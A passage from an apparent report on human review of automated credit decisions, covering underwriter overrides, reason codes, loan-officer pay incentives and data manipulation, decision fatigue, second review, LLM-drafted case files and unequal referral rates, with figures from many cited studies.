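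Khoei reports that lenders with underwriters shifted 2.6 per cent of their loans to manual review after the pandemic began, but the sign of the estimate suggests that these lenders automated more. The estimate compares fully automated lenders with mixed ones, which also use underwriters, and shows that automation fell at the fully automated lenders relative to the mixed ones. Since the fully automated lenders had almost no room to change, automation must have risen at the mixed lenders. Among loans near the Nissan and Volkswagen thresholds, the average automated share also rose, from about 28 to 41 per cent. These are shares of loans made, so the lenders might have referred more applications and approved fewer of them, but the figures are not good evidence that human review expanded.

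Some lenders seem to have moved towards manual review in an earlier crisis. *Rise of the Machines* cites a May 2008 article in the trade publication Ward's Auto, headlined "Lenders deactivate automated decision-making". Switching off automation altogether would leave underwriters to decide every application, including the many that a model could still decide well.

A lender can make room for the most useful new reviews by dropping the least useful existing ones, such as those at the edges of the review band. Clerks can resolve mismatched addresses and missing payslips, leaving underwriters free for cases that need judgement. The lender can also temporarily lower the maximum loan or loan-to-value ratio that the software may approve, and offer applicants above the limit a smaller loan instead of a review. This rule would apply some of the caution that Khoei attributes to underwriters, and a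 lender with no underwriters could use it too.

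## What the underwriter sees and when an override is allowed

An underwriter who opens a referred application knows that the software did not decide it. The lender chooses what else to show, such as the model's score, the facts it is based on and the reasons for it. The lender also chooses which parts of the result the underwriter may change and what they must write down. These choices affect how often underwriters override the model and whether they do so in the right cases.

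### Review behind a yellow light

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) describes how review works for German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. It draws on interviews with 19 experts. Ten worked for lenders, and the others came from organisations such as the credit bureau Schufa, the financial regulator BaFin and debt-counselling services.

A German bank's software typically combines the bank's own records with an outside credit score and shows the result as a traffic light. Front-desk staff should generally approve on green and reject on red. If the light is yellow, they contact a risk analyst, who applies further criteria and can decide largely independently of the system.

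An analyst who sees only the colour yellow, and not the score, can't tell whether the applicant was close to approval or close to rejection. This matters less if the analyst will reassess the whole application anyway. Hiding the score also stops staff from reading too much into a difference of a few points.

Many staff misunderstood the software. Managers told the researchers that it followed fairly simple rules, but employees who used it every day called it AI, and even some experts greatly overestimated what it could do. That could lead an employee to assume that the system has already factored in information it has no field for.

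One bank adviser described a couple living on the man's severance pay, which would easily last the ten months until his pension began. The system treated him as having no income, so only a person could approve the loan. But staff can also use their discretion badly. An adviser described colleagues who refused a customer because the bank had once had a default in that customer's industry. Züger and colleagues did not collect repayment data, so the interviews can't show whether this discretion improves lending overall.

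### Counting the same fact twice

An underwriter who sees both the score and the facts behind it may count a fact twice. Suppose a missed payment doubles an applicant's odds of default (the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment), which raises the model's estimate of the default probability from 3.6 per cent to 7 per cent. The underwriter then notices the missed payment in the credit report and doubles the odds again, which raises the probability to 13 per cent.

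If the lender breaks even at 10 per cent, as in the earlier example, the underwriter therefore declines an applicant who was worth approving. The same mistake can also help an applicant, for example if the underwriter counts a long employment record in their favour when it has already raised the score.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, the benefit of showing someone a recommendation is the value of the information it adds to what the person already knows, minus the loss from the person's mistakes in using it. The mistake in the model is to treat the recommendation as independent evidence when it rests partly on facts the person has also seen.

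The result depends on the overlap, the share of the model's information that adds nothing to what the person knows. When the overlap is low, seeing the recommendation always helps. When it is intermediate, a weak model's recommendation makes decisions worse, and only a stronger model's improves them. When it is high, either the person or the model should decide alone. At every level of overlap, a model that keeps improving eventually does better alone than with a person, unless people also get better at using it.

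This result is theoretical, but it suggests that what an underwriter should see depends on the work they do. An underwriter who telephones employers can more safely see the score than one who mainly rereads the credit report, because their information overlaps less with the model's.

Telling underwriters which facts the model uses may also help them decide when to override it. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) in which people forecast demand with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to take a fixed average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. Knowing the algorithm's inputs helped them judge when to depart from its forecast.

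Suppose the model estimates a 6 per cent chance of default and the underwriter estimates 20 per cent. The average, 13 per cent, is probably too low if the underwriter has just learned that the applicant lost their job, and probably too high if the underwriter has only reread the credit report.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

A lender can ask for the underwriter's decision before showing the algorithm's recommendation. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) used this order in *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment on loan applications. Evaluators made an initial decision, saw the recommendation, and then made a final decision. Submissions to the journal issue closed in December 2022, so the algorithm is older than the ones lenders can use now.

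The final decisions were better than those made by the people or the algorithm alone. Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, reports gains in both approving good applicants and denying bad ones. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu puts more emphasis on a fall in wrongful rejections, which came without a significant rise in risky approvals.

Lu also says that the algorithm was already highly accurate. The improvement came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. Suppose, for example, that an algorithm decides 90 of 100 applications correctly. If an evaluator overrides it 8 times and is right in 5 of those cases, the number of correct decisions rises to 92. With 30 overrides, of which 9 are right, it falls to 78, even though the evaluator has corrected 9 of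 the algorithm's 10 mistakes.

Evaluators chose their overrides best when the algorithm's output seemed inconsistent, for example when it recommended rejecting someone but the main factors it listed were favourable. Evaluators also disagreed with its recommendations more when they assessed applications differently, but those differences did not improve the final decisions. A lender could therefore have its software flag apparent inconsistencies instead of encouraging underwriters to disagree more in general.

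Every evaluator decided before seeing the recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether this order is better than showing the recommendation first. Asking for a first decision takes time, but it gives the lender a record of the underwriter's judgment without the model. Deciding first may also make people reluctant to change their minds. *Managers Versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) cites a study by Carter and Hersh (2020) in which most managers at a large bank did not change their beliefs after seeing a model's insights about loans.

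The instructions that accompany a recommendation may also matter. Lu's page describes a micro-lending experiment, conducted with Ware, Raghu and Shao, in which the instructions presented evaluators as the primary authority in the decision. These evaluators processed information more deeply and were more discerning about the AI's recommendations, without making worse decisions or using more mental effort. In another experiment by the same team, prompting evaluators to consider the borrower's perspective and circumstances made their decisions more accurate. Both papers were under review when Lu described them.

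### When the model's reasons help

Wang and colleagues also varied how much information evaluators had about each applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. In all four combinations, people and the algorithm did better together than either did alone. Showing the reasons increased this benefit when evaluators had a lot of information, but reduced it when they had little.

One possible explanation is that evaluators can check the algorithm's reasons only if they have other information to compare them with. If the algorithm gives low income as a reason for rejection, an evaluator with bank statements can look for income it missed. An evaluator who has only the application form may just count the low income against the applicant again. Lu told ASU News that showing the reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed but made their overrides more selective and effective. That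 fits the results with rich information better than those with limited information.

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found a similar pattern in a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. They varied the amount of information, whether people worked with the machine, and whether it explained its recommendations. Human involvement significantly reduced the default rate, compared with the machine deciding alone, when people had both more information and explanations. With only one of the two, people did not improve on the machine's decisions.

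According to Lu and Zhang, this combination led evaluators to reconsider their decisions. They connected newly available facts with overlooked ones, some of which could correct the machine's mistakes. This is encouraging for human review, but the evidence is limited because Lu and Zhang worked on both experiments, and neither tested mortgage or car-loan underwriters who handle only borderline cases.

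Underwriters also have to read the explanations for automated decisions. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a US lender. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they looked at the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations, which could reveal that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. They avoided the explanations less when these appeared purely financial or when borrowers' demographic details were hidden. In a further experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented what they already knew and would have improved their decisions. A lender that wants underwriters to use explanations should therefore display them by default, without requiring a click.

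### Changing the price, the amount or the inputs

Some underwriters can only approve or decline, while others can also change the loan amount, interest rate or other terms. Changing the terms can make a good application workable, for example by reducing a loan that the applicant could not otherwise afford. But it also gives underwriters more ways to lend badly. In the subprime car experiment, underwriters set low rates on risky loans, which helped them win auctions. Chen and colleagues expect human changes to add less value when staff have personal connections or are under pressure to meet targets.

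One compromise is to let underwriters make changes that reduce the lender's risk on their own, but require a second approval for changes that increase it. For example, an underwriter could ask for a larger down payment alone, but would need a colleague's agreement to lower the interest rate. The lender should also recalculate the default probability after the terms change, since a smaller loan may be safer.

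In business lending, managers may change the risk rating itself. Harding and Vasconcelos studied 37,449 ratings of 4,414 firms at a large US commercial bank from 2010 to 2018. A scorecard rated each loan from 1 (safest) to 15 (riskiest). A manager then reviewed the rating and could change it before the bank decided on the loan.

Managers raised the risk rating more often than they lowered it. The most common scorecard rating was 9. Among loans that started at 9 and ended within two steps of it, managers left the rating unchanged on 63 per cent, raised it on 26 per cent and lowered it on 11 per cent. They made most of their changes in the middle of the range, and some were large, such as from 7 to 13.

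Harding and Vasconcelos trained algorithms that correctly predicted the managers' final ratings more than 95 per cent of the time. The inputs included the scorecard rating, the firm's finances and the bank's assessments of the firm's leaders. Financial data had the most influence, which suggests that much of what managers did was regular enough to build into a model. But someone still had to assess the leaders, for example on how well they had responded to a downturn. Each firm also received more than eight ratings on average, which may have made the managers' decisions easier to predict than they would be for new borrowers.

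The 95 per cent figure measures agreement with managers, not lending quality. The data contained only 359 defaults, and Harding and Vasconcelos did not analyse whether the managers' changes predicted repayment. Managers' discretion seems to have shrunk over the nine years, perhaps because the scorecard improved or because the bank came to rely on it more.

The managers could also change the figures entered in the scorecard, for example by using the bank's own valuation of a firm's property. This changes the preliminary rating without appearing as an override, and the researchers could not observe it. Correcting an error is legitimate, but a lender needs to record the old figure, the new figure and the evidence for the change. Otherwise, staff who have reached their override limit could get the same result by editing the inputs.

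Bypassing the system can hide human decisions too. One banker interviewed by Züger and colleagues recalled that an employee had processed a home loan for parents on parental leave entirely by hand. A count of the system recommendations that staff rejected might miss such a case, so the lender should record it separately.

### Reason codes, limits and second review

A reason code is a short, standard entry that records why an underwriter overrode the model. The FDIC describes overrides of the cut-off as introducing information that the scoring system does not consider. This suggests that each code should identify a fact missing from the score and the evidence for it. "Debt repaid since credit report, lender's letter seen" does this, but "strong applicant" does not, and neither does "recent missed payment" if the payment has already lowered the score.

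Gut feelings are harder to code. A financial researcher told Züger and colleagues about a German bank that would refuse a consumer loan if the employee had a bad feeling about it, even when everything looked good. A lender could treat such a feeling as a reason to investigate further, but not as enough to justify an override.

The FDIC's 2007 manual tells bank examiners to expect banks to use overrides with considerable caution. It equates a high volume of overrides with having no cut-off score, because the bank takes on different risks from those its scoring system was meant to accept. Examiners review the number and types of overrides, check that managers read the override reports and track how the loans perform, and assess the effect on the quality of the bank's loans. The chapter on scoring gives no maximum override rate, and accepts that overrides may rise temporarily while staff gain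 confidence in a new system.

A single limit for all overrides would not reflect how much more a mistake costs on the low side than on the high side. In the same example, a low-side override that ends in default wipes out the profit on nine good loans, while a high-side override that turns away a good payer loses the profit on one.

A strict monthly limit on overrides can also produce arbitrary decisions. Underwriters who use up their allowance by the 20th must decline an applicant on the 25th whom they would have approved on the 5th. Lenders may do better to investigate when overrides exceed a set level. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003) treats frequent overrides as a sign that the scoring system doesn't match the lender's policies or objectives. In that case, changing the model or the policy would address the cause.

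The same publication recommends consistent second-review guidelines that clearly explain the judgemental factors and cut-off scores. In it, Chris Aldridge of Fifth Third Bank describes a weekly second review of every mortgage the bank had denied to a minority applicant. The reviewers included the manager of the mortgage business and staff from compliance and community affairs. The bank also audited the fairness of its lending at least twice a year.

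Second review often covers only approvals that go against the model, so underwriters can avoid extra work by declining. Reviewing a sample of declines as well would reduce that temptation. The lender also needs to know about exceptions made outside the company. Dan Immergluck, who also contributed to the 2003 publication, warns that lenders could leave discriminatory overrides to mortgage brokers and report few or none of their own.

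### Case files drafted by language models

Language models can now read an applicant's documents, compare them with the application and draft a case file for the underwriter. The underwriter may then see a summary before any original document, so what the draft includes could affect the decision.

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes an academic prototype of such a system. The prototype gives the reviewer a default probability, the factors that most affected it, relevant passages from a lending policy and figures about other loans. It keeps these items separate so the reviewer can trace their sources, and leaves the final decision to a person. Tiwari trained the default model on about 1.1 million loans that the online lender LendingClub made between 2007 and 2016, and tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018.

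The individual parts worked fairly well. The search tool ranked the correct policy section first for 26 of 28 test questions. The system sent 43 of 45 requests to the right tool and correctly answered all six test questions about loan data. Adjusting the model's probabilities reduced the average gap between predicted and actual default rates from 29 to 6 percentage points. But Tiwari tested the complete workflow on only one applicant and checked that every part of the file was present and valid. The tests did not measure whether underwriters make better decisions with such a file.

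The prototype also shows how a reviewer could count the same information twice. Its default model uses the interest rate and grade that LendingClub assigned to each loan, which both reflect LendingClub's view of the risk. A reviewer who saw a high default probability and then marked the applicant down for a poor grade would be counting the grade twice. A case file could reduce this problem by labelling the facts the model has already used.

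If a draft gives the wrong income or leaves out a redundancy notice, the underwriter may never open the document that would reveal the problem. An accurate draft that gave only average cash flow would still hide the large jumps that prompted the loan officers Liu studied to look more closely. Drafts should therefore link each statement to its source, and list unusual figures and conflicts between documents near the top.

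A lender could test drafts on old applications by planting errors in some of the drafts and counting how many the underwriters catch. It could also give some underwriters the draft and others the original documents, and compare their decisions and the time they take.

Applicants use language models too, which can make their applications less informative. Lu's page describes an experiment, run with Dhillon, Gao and Zhang, in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications. The researchers varied the share of applications written with a language model's help from none to 75 per cent. At 15 to 30 per cent, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers and defaults did not change. At 60 to 75 per cent, the applications were so similar in style that evaluators found it harder to tell borrowers apart. They put in less effort and became more cautious about approving loans,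 and loan performance and access to credit worsened.

A lender's drafting software might have a similar effect if it summarised every applicant's explanation in the same polished style. Including the applicant's original answers in the file would let underwriters check what the summary left out, though many applicants may now use a language model to write those answers too.

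## How reviewers' pay, workload and supervision affect their decisions

A reviewer who earns more by approving loans may approve a bad one even when the case file is clear. Most research on this problem covers loan officers, but an underwriter with a volume target has a similar reason to approve too many loans.

### What a commission rewards

Suppose an underwriter earns $50 for each approval. If the lender earns $600 on a repaid loan and loses $5,400 on a default, as in the earlier example, approving an applicant with a 15 per cent chance of default costs the lender an average of $300. The underwriter still earns $50, and has no reason to call an employer who might reveal a problem.

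The lender could deduct an amount *d* from the underwriter's pay for each default. The underwriter then gains on average from approving anyone whose default probability is below 50/*d*. A deduction of $500 puts that limit at 10 per cent, the lender's own break-even point. But if only half of defaults happen soon enough to affect the underwriter's pay, the limit rises to 20 per cent. A nervous underwriter might instead decline a fairly safe applicant, because $50 seems too little for the risk of losing $500.

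### A bonus for bringing in business

In January 2005 a large US commercial bank changed the pay of about half the small-business loan officers in its New England division. All the officers had previously earned a fixed salary. Those in the pilot now received 80 per cent of their old salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus depended on the amount they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of their decisions.

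Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, used more than 30,000 applications to compare the two groups before and after the change. The bank chose officers for the pilot by which of its two computer systems held their personnel records, not at random, but the two groups' applications and loans had looked alike in 2004.

The bank hoped officers would find new customers, but neither the number nor the quality of applications detectably changed. Instead, officers approved more of the applications they received. In the 2017 revision of the paper, new loans rose by 31 per cent and loan size by 15 per cent relative to the control group. Officers on the bonus lent more than the borrower requested in 17.4 per cent of cases, compared with about 3.5 per cent in the control group.

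The bonus group's loans had a default rate of 5.2 per cent, against 4.2 per cent for the other group, counting a loan as in default if it was 90 days overdue within 12 months. After adjusting for the officer, month and industry, the researchers estimated the increase at 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 4.3 per cent. The extra loans were probably much worse than average. If 100 loans with a default rate of 4.3 per cent become 131 loans with a rate of 5.5 per cent, defaults rise from 4.3 to 7.2, so about 9 per cent of the 31 extra loans default. This assumes that the original 100 loans perform as before, although some of them probably became riskier because they were larger.

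The approved borrowers looked no riskier on paper than the control group's. Officers on the bonus gave nearly twice as much weight to outside credit scores and about two-thirds less to their own risk ratings, which partly reflected what they had learned from interviews. Nobody recorded what officers had learned and disregarded, so Agarwal and Ben-David infer from the rise in defaults that these officers ignored unfavourable soft information. The larger loans also explain part of the rise.

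The bonus also made defaults harder to predict. A model fitted to the bank's 2004 loans predicted defaults in 2005 on loans made by salaried officers, but not on loans made by officers on the bonus. It failed mainly on loans larger than the borrower had requested, which had been rare in 2004.

The bank had tried to protect quality by withholding the bonus from officers if reviewers found more than 5 per cent of their approvals unsatisfactory. Such a review can easily miss loans that look sound on paper. Monthly monitoring of defaults worked better. In early 2006 the risk management division warned that defaults were higher than expected, and the bank put everyone back on a fixed salary.

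### Re-entering data until an application passes

A lender can bar loan officers from overriding automated decisions, but officers may still influence those decisions through the data they enter. At one European bank, software rejected any consumer loan application with a rating below the required standard, and officers could not override the rejection. However, they entered the applicant's income, costs, assets and debts, and could change these figures and request a new rating.

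They also had a reason to do so. Their bonus, worth up to 25 per cent of salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans but not on defaults, and the bank ranked officers against each other at least weekly. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) covers 242,011 applications to this bank from May 2008 to June 2010. Most officers didn't know that a little-used risk system had stored every attempt at a rating.

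In one case from May 2009, an applicant for a €4,000 loan had a monthly income of €1,900 and debts of €23,000. The application received a rating of 12, but the bank required 11 or better. The officer changed the income to €1,950 and the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. Finally, the officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and made the loan.

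Officers made more attempts when an application's first rating just missed the cut-off. Until the end of 2008 the worst acceptable rating was 14, and officers made an average of 2.09 attempts on applications first rated 14 and 3.23 on those first rated 15. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off to 11 but left officers' sales targets unchanged. The average then rose from 1.93 attempts at a first rating of 11 to 2.76 at 12. Between the first and last attempts, ratings improved by an average of 0.61 notches for applications that had initially failed, but by only 0.02 for those that had passed.

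At the cut-off, loans with more attempts defaulted more often, which would not be expected if the changes were all honest corrections. Among loans that ended exactly at the cut-off before 2009, 12.2 per cent of those with more than two attempts defaulted within 12 months, compared with 7.1 per cent of the others. After the cut-off changed, the figures at the new cut-off were 10.1 and 7.8 per cent. There was no significant difference at better ratings, where officers had less to gain from changing the data.

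Default was more likely when attempts followed each other quickly and when officers had reduced the applicant's debts or costs. Officers needed documents to prove added income or assets, but could lower debts by leaving some out. The bank checked documents for a random sample of loans, but this evidently didn't deter every officer.

In the published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Loan officers no longer had discretion over the lending decision, but they could still influence the data.

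### Officers who can change an AI recommendation

The Chinese small-business lender studied by Chen and colleagues automated all its decisions from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back. One reason was a 24 per cent cap on interest rates, which limited how much the lender could charge for risk. Its AI model now recommends approval or rejection and, in either case, an amount, interest rate and term. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who can change any of these.

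The April 2026 version of the paper covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. Officers lent more than the AI recommended, for longer and at lower rates:

| Average per loan | AI recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit (yuan; estimated for the AI) | 12,109 | 13,153 |

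The officers therefore raised profit by an estimated average of 1,044 yuan per loan, or 8.6 per cent, although they lowered it on about 43 per cent of loans.

Chen and colleagues looked for circumstances in which officers did better or worse, partly by classifying the notes officers wrote to justify each decision. The next table gives the change in officers' contribution associated with each circumstance, in percentage points of the amount lent. The last two columns cover the parts of the year before and after 1 July 2024, when the company changed how it evaluated officers.

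| Circumstance | All 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long notes | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Notes discuss business prospects | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Notes mention family support | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
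| Sales staff in a remote area | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind on approvals that day | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requested data the AI had already used | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Busiest hours of the day | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Just before or after a holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

The first five rows measure soft information. For instance, one officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. The next three concern incentives. Officers may favour people from their own province, and they find it harder to visit and supervise the staff who prepare applications in remote areas. They were also under pressure to keep up with colleagues, because the company displayed everyone's progress on a large screen in the meeting room.

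Chen and colleagues interpret the two rows on outside loans and repeated data requests as signs that officers distrusted the AI. One officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model". But an officer might also ask for a document because something in the case seems wrong, so a request is weak evidence of distrust. All 12 circumstances together, along with the month, industry and officer, explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in officers' contribution, so a lender could not use them to predict reliably which applications need a person.

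### When pay came to count defaults

Before July 2024, officers received a salary and a bonus, and the company did not explicitly take the quality of their loans into account. Under the new policy, half of an officer's evaluation depended on the number of loans approved and half on the default rate of loans approved in the previous 12 months.

Soft information about family support and business prospects then became more valuable, which suggests officers collected it more carefully or used it more honestly. The harm associated with a shared home province fell by four-fifths. But pressure to keep up with colleagues became more harmful, perhaps because volume still made up half of the evaluation. Officers also did worse in busy hours, possibly because they were putting more effort into each case.

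The new pay rule may not have caused all of this. At about the same time, the company separated the loan officers' department from the one that brought in applications, which could also have reduced pressure to approve. No officers stayed under the old rules for comparison. The researchers also had to drop loans with payments still to come, which probably removed more loans from the second half of the year. The table shows how the effect of each circumstance changed, not whether officers' overall contribution rose.

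### Whether the officers really added 1,044 yuan

The comparison includes only approved loans, because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping data on rejected applicants. This omission may matter less than it seems. According to the company, officers rarely reject an applicant the AI would approve, so most of the missing applicants are people whom both rejected.

A bigger difficulty is that the AI would have rejected 61 per cent of the borrowers in the sample. Chen and colleagues assume that, without these low-side overrides, the company would have lent someone else the amount the AI suggested, at the previous month's average interest rate and with the same repayment record. If the money had sat unused, the officers' contribution would be the whole profit on these loans. If the company had lent the full amount the officers approved to someone else, their contribution would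 be much smaller, or negative.

Loan size matters just as much. The researchers assume that under the AI's lower limits, borrowers would have drawn proportionally less and been equally likely to default. A larger loan to someone who repays therefore counts in the officer's favour. Differences in the amount lent explain over a third of the variation in officers' contribution, far more than differences in interest rate or term.

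The AI's terms earned 9.5 yuan per 100 yuan of credit, compared with 8.1 yuan for the officers' terms. The officers approved 34,899 yuan more per loan and earned 1,044 yuan more, a return of about 3 per cent on the extra credit. The extra lending was worthwhile if the company had spare money. If it could have lent the same money to other borrowers on the AI's terms, it would have earned about 3,300 yuan.

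Equal default risk is also a strong assumption, since a larger loan may be harder to repay, though a lower rate and longer term should help. About 16 per cent of the loans defaulted, which this company defines as falling more than 10 days behind. It nearly always recovered the money it had lent, sometimes by contacting borrowers' relatives and associates to shame the borrowers into paying. A lender that loses most of the loan when a borrower defaults could lose far more by making larger loans to people the AI would reject.

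The evidence that officers' incentives matter is stronger than the evidence that officers add profit. In one check, the researchers assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount whatever their limit, unless the AI's limit was too low to allow it. All three incentive measures remained significant, but only two of the five soft-information measures did, and the effect of busy hours was no longer significant. The estimate of officers' average effect on profit also changed, from about −0.5 per cent of the amount lent in the 2025 version of the paper to +0.2 per cent in the 2026 version.

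### Tired reviewers

In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (2021), Baer and Schnall examined a month of work by 30 credit officers at a large bank in 2016. The officers decided 26,501 requests from business borrowers who wanted easier terms on existing loans, an average of 46 per officer per day. Software had already dealt with the simpler requests. The officers approved 40 per cent, so rejection was the more common decision and presumably the easier one.

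For a typical request, the estimated chance of approval was 36.3 per cent before 11 am. It was 3 to 4 percentage points lower between 11 am and 2 pm, recovered by 3 pm, and was nearly 4 points lower again after 5 pm. Officers usually took lunch between 1 and 3 pm, so the pattern is consistent with fatigue before lunch and at the end of the day. An electronic system set the order of cases, and requests decided at midday were about as likely to end in repayment as others, so officers don't seem to have saved difficult cases for particular hours.

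Baer and Schnall estimate that early-morning standards would have led to 569 more approvals, 32 more repaid loans and $509,023 more in repayments that month. Their simulation assumes that easier terms caused the higher repayment among approved borrowers, but officers may have approved borrowers who were more likely to repay anyway. The result also may not apply to new applications, because refusing a new applicant loses only the profit on the loan, while refusing to help a struggling borrower can lose money the bank has already lent.

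The researchers did not know when officers took breaks, and a larger study outside lending casts doubt on decision fatigue in general. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tested whether nurses on a Swedish medical advice line judged calls differently when tired. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and compared nurses at different points in their shifts, and before and after breaks. They avoided comparing times of day because different kinds of patient call at different hours. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

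The lending studies also differ on when decisions are worst. The Chinese officers added less profit from 10 to 11 in the morning and from 4 to 5 in the afternoon, when they approved the most loans. The officers in the restructuring study approved requests at about their normal rate during those hours. A long queue may matter more than the time of day, but there isn't enough evidence in either study to tell.

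### Soft information written for a checker

Having a second person approve each assessment seems an obvious remedy for bad incentives. But the first person may then write the assessment differently.

*Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) studied 10,568 ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks from 2006 to 2013. A loan officer judged the client as below average, average or above average on seven questions about its management and prospects. Software combined the answers with financial data into a rating from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), which the officer could override by filing a report with reasons. In 77 per cent of cases, a risk manager then had to approve the result. Officers could tell in advance which cases would need approval, because the rules depended on the officer's rank and how much the client owed.

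Officers proposed ratings about 0.2 notches higher for otherwise similar clients when the rating needed approval, equivalent to raising one rating in five by a notch. Risk managers reversed about one override in six, but they hardly corrected for generous answers to the seven questions. To raise ratings, experienced officers relied more on those answers, while less experienced officers relied more on overrides. Officers did not change their behaviour on the next rating after having one corrected.

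The banks did not choose at random which ratings needed approval, and the clients whose ratings needed it were larger. Three of the banks required approval for nearly all ratings or almost none, so some of the difference could reflect how those banks work. At the one bank with a good mix of ratings that did and did not need approval, the estimate was 0.16 notches, but it fell to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for officers' experience.

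At the two banks with repayment data, officers' judgements still helped predict default. Clients whose ratings officers had raised were less likely to default, whether or not a risk manager had to approve the rating. The risk managers' corrections did not predict default. In Berg's mortgage study, by contrast, risk managers on fixed salaries halved defaults. Those risk managers could reject the loan itself, and judging a mortgage application probably depends less on things that only the loan officer knows.

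Giving loan officers more responsibility may make their assessments more informative. In *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015) examined reforms in 2002 and 2003 that gave individual loan officers at many Chinese banks more authority. After the reforms, the banks' internal risk ratings better predicted how loans turned out.

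### Safeguards and warning signs

A fixed salary removes the direct reward for approving loans, but managers can recreate it with targets and public rankings. A lender that wants to pay officers for good decisions needs enough loans per officer to judge those decisions. In the European consumer-loan study, officers made an average of about 21 loans each, and 2.5 per cent of loans defaulted within a year. That is about half a default per officer, so a bonus based on defaults would mostly reward luck. The Chinese officers approved an average of 792 loans each in 2024, which gives a much more reliable default rate.

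The lender also has to wait long enough before judging an underwriter's loans. The risky car loans that underwriters bunched below a loan-to-value ratio of 125 per cent looked almost normal after a year. Holding back part of the bonus for two or three years would allow time for problems to appear. A bonus that counts only defaults encourages underwriters to decline applications, so managers should also watch approval rates at each credit score.

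To prevent data manipulation, the lender can take debt figures directly from a credit bureau and log who changed the application data and when. If an application fails and then passes after a change, a different person should see the supporting document. The lender should also lower sales targets when it tightens its cut-off.

A second reviewer should ask for evidence to support both favourable qualitative answers and overrides. Alternatively, the lender could let the first assessment stand and check a random sample afterwards, although Brown and colleagues did not test this. Lenders can also easily reassign applicants who have a personal connection to the reviewer and schedule regular breaks, though the evidence on fatigue is mixed.

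Most warning signs have innocent explanations too, so each needs a further check:

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals rise but applications do not | The lender relaxed its policy | Approval rates at each score, by reviewer |
| More borrowers get more than they requested | Applicants asked for too little | Recorded reasons and early missed payments |
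| Applications pass after several quick changes | Staff corrected typing errors | Whether corrections also make applications fail |
| Qualitative answers are better when a second person must approve | These clients are stronger | Defaults among clients with the same answers |
| The model stops predicting defaults for some reviewers | They handle unusual cases | Loan sizes and terms compared with past loans |
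| Approval rates fall during a shift | Harder cases arrive later | Results after putting cases in random order |

Checks should also be more frequent when officers are most tempted to manipulate ratings. At the European bank, Berg and colleagues found that officers with weak sales manipulated them more as the end of the year approached.

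## Unequal treatment of applicants in referral and review

A review process can improve a lender's decisions overall and still treat some groups of applicants worse than others. Lenders may refer more applicants from one group, underwriters may decide similar cases differently, and delays or requests for documents may burden some applicants more than others. Most of the evidence concerns race in US mortgage lending, where lenders must report applicants' race and ethnicity.

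### How a neutral rule refers one group more often

Suppose a lender receives applications from two groups of 100 people, A and B, who are equally likely to default. The model sorts applicants with full credit files well. It gives 60 per cent of them a default probability of 2 per cent, 20 per cent a probability of 8 per cent, and the rest 30 per cent. It can't tell applicants with thin files apart, so it gives them all the average, 8.8 per cent. Ten people in group A have thin files, compared with 50 in group B. With the earlier review band of 4.4 to 14.1 per cent, the outcomes are:

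| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 54 | 30 |
| Referral | 28 | 60 |
| Automatic decline | 18 | 10 |

The lender refers more than twice as many people from group B as from the other group, even though the referral rule does not use group membership and the model's estimates are right on average for both groups.

A group that is referred more often isn't always rejected more often. If the underwriter approves 85 per cent of the good payers referred, the lender turns away about 16 good payers in group A and 15 in group B, because fewer people in group B are automatically declined. But thin files may be harder to judge. If the underwriter approves only 70 per cent of good payers with thin files, the figures become 18 and 22. More people in group B also have to wait for a decision. If a tenth of referred applicants give up, the lender loses about three people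 from group A and six from group B.

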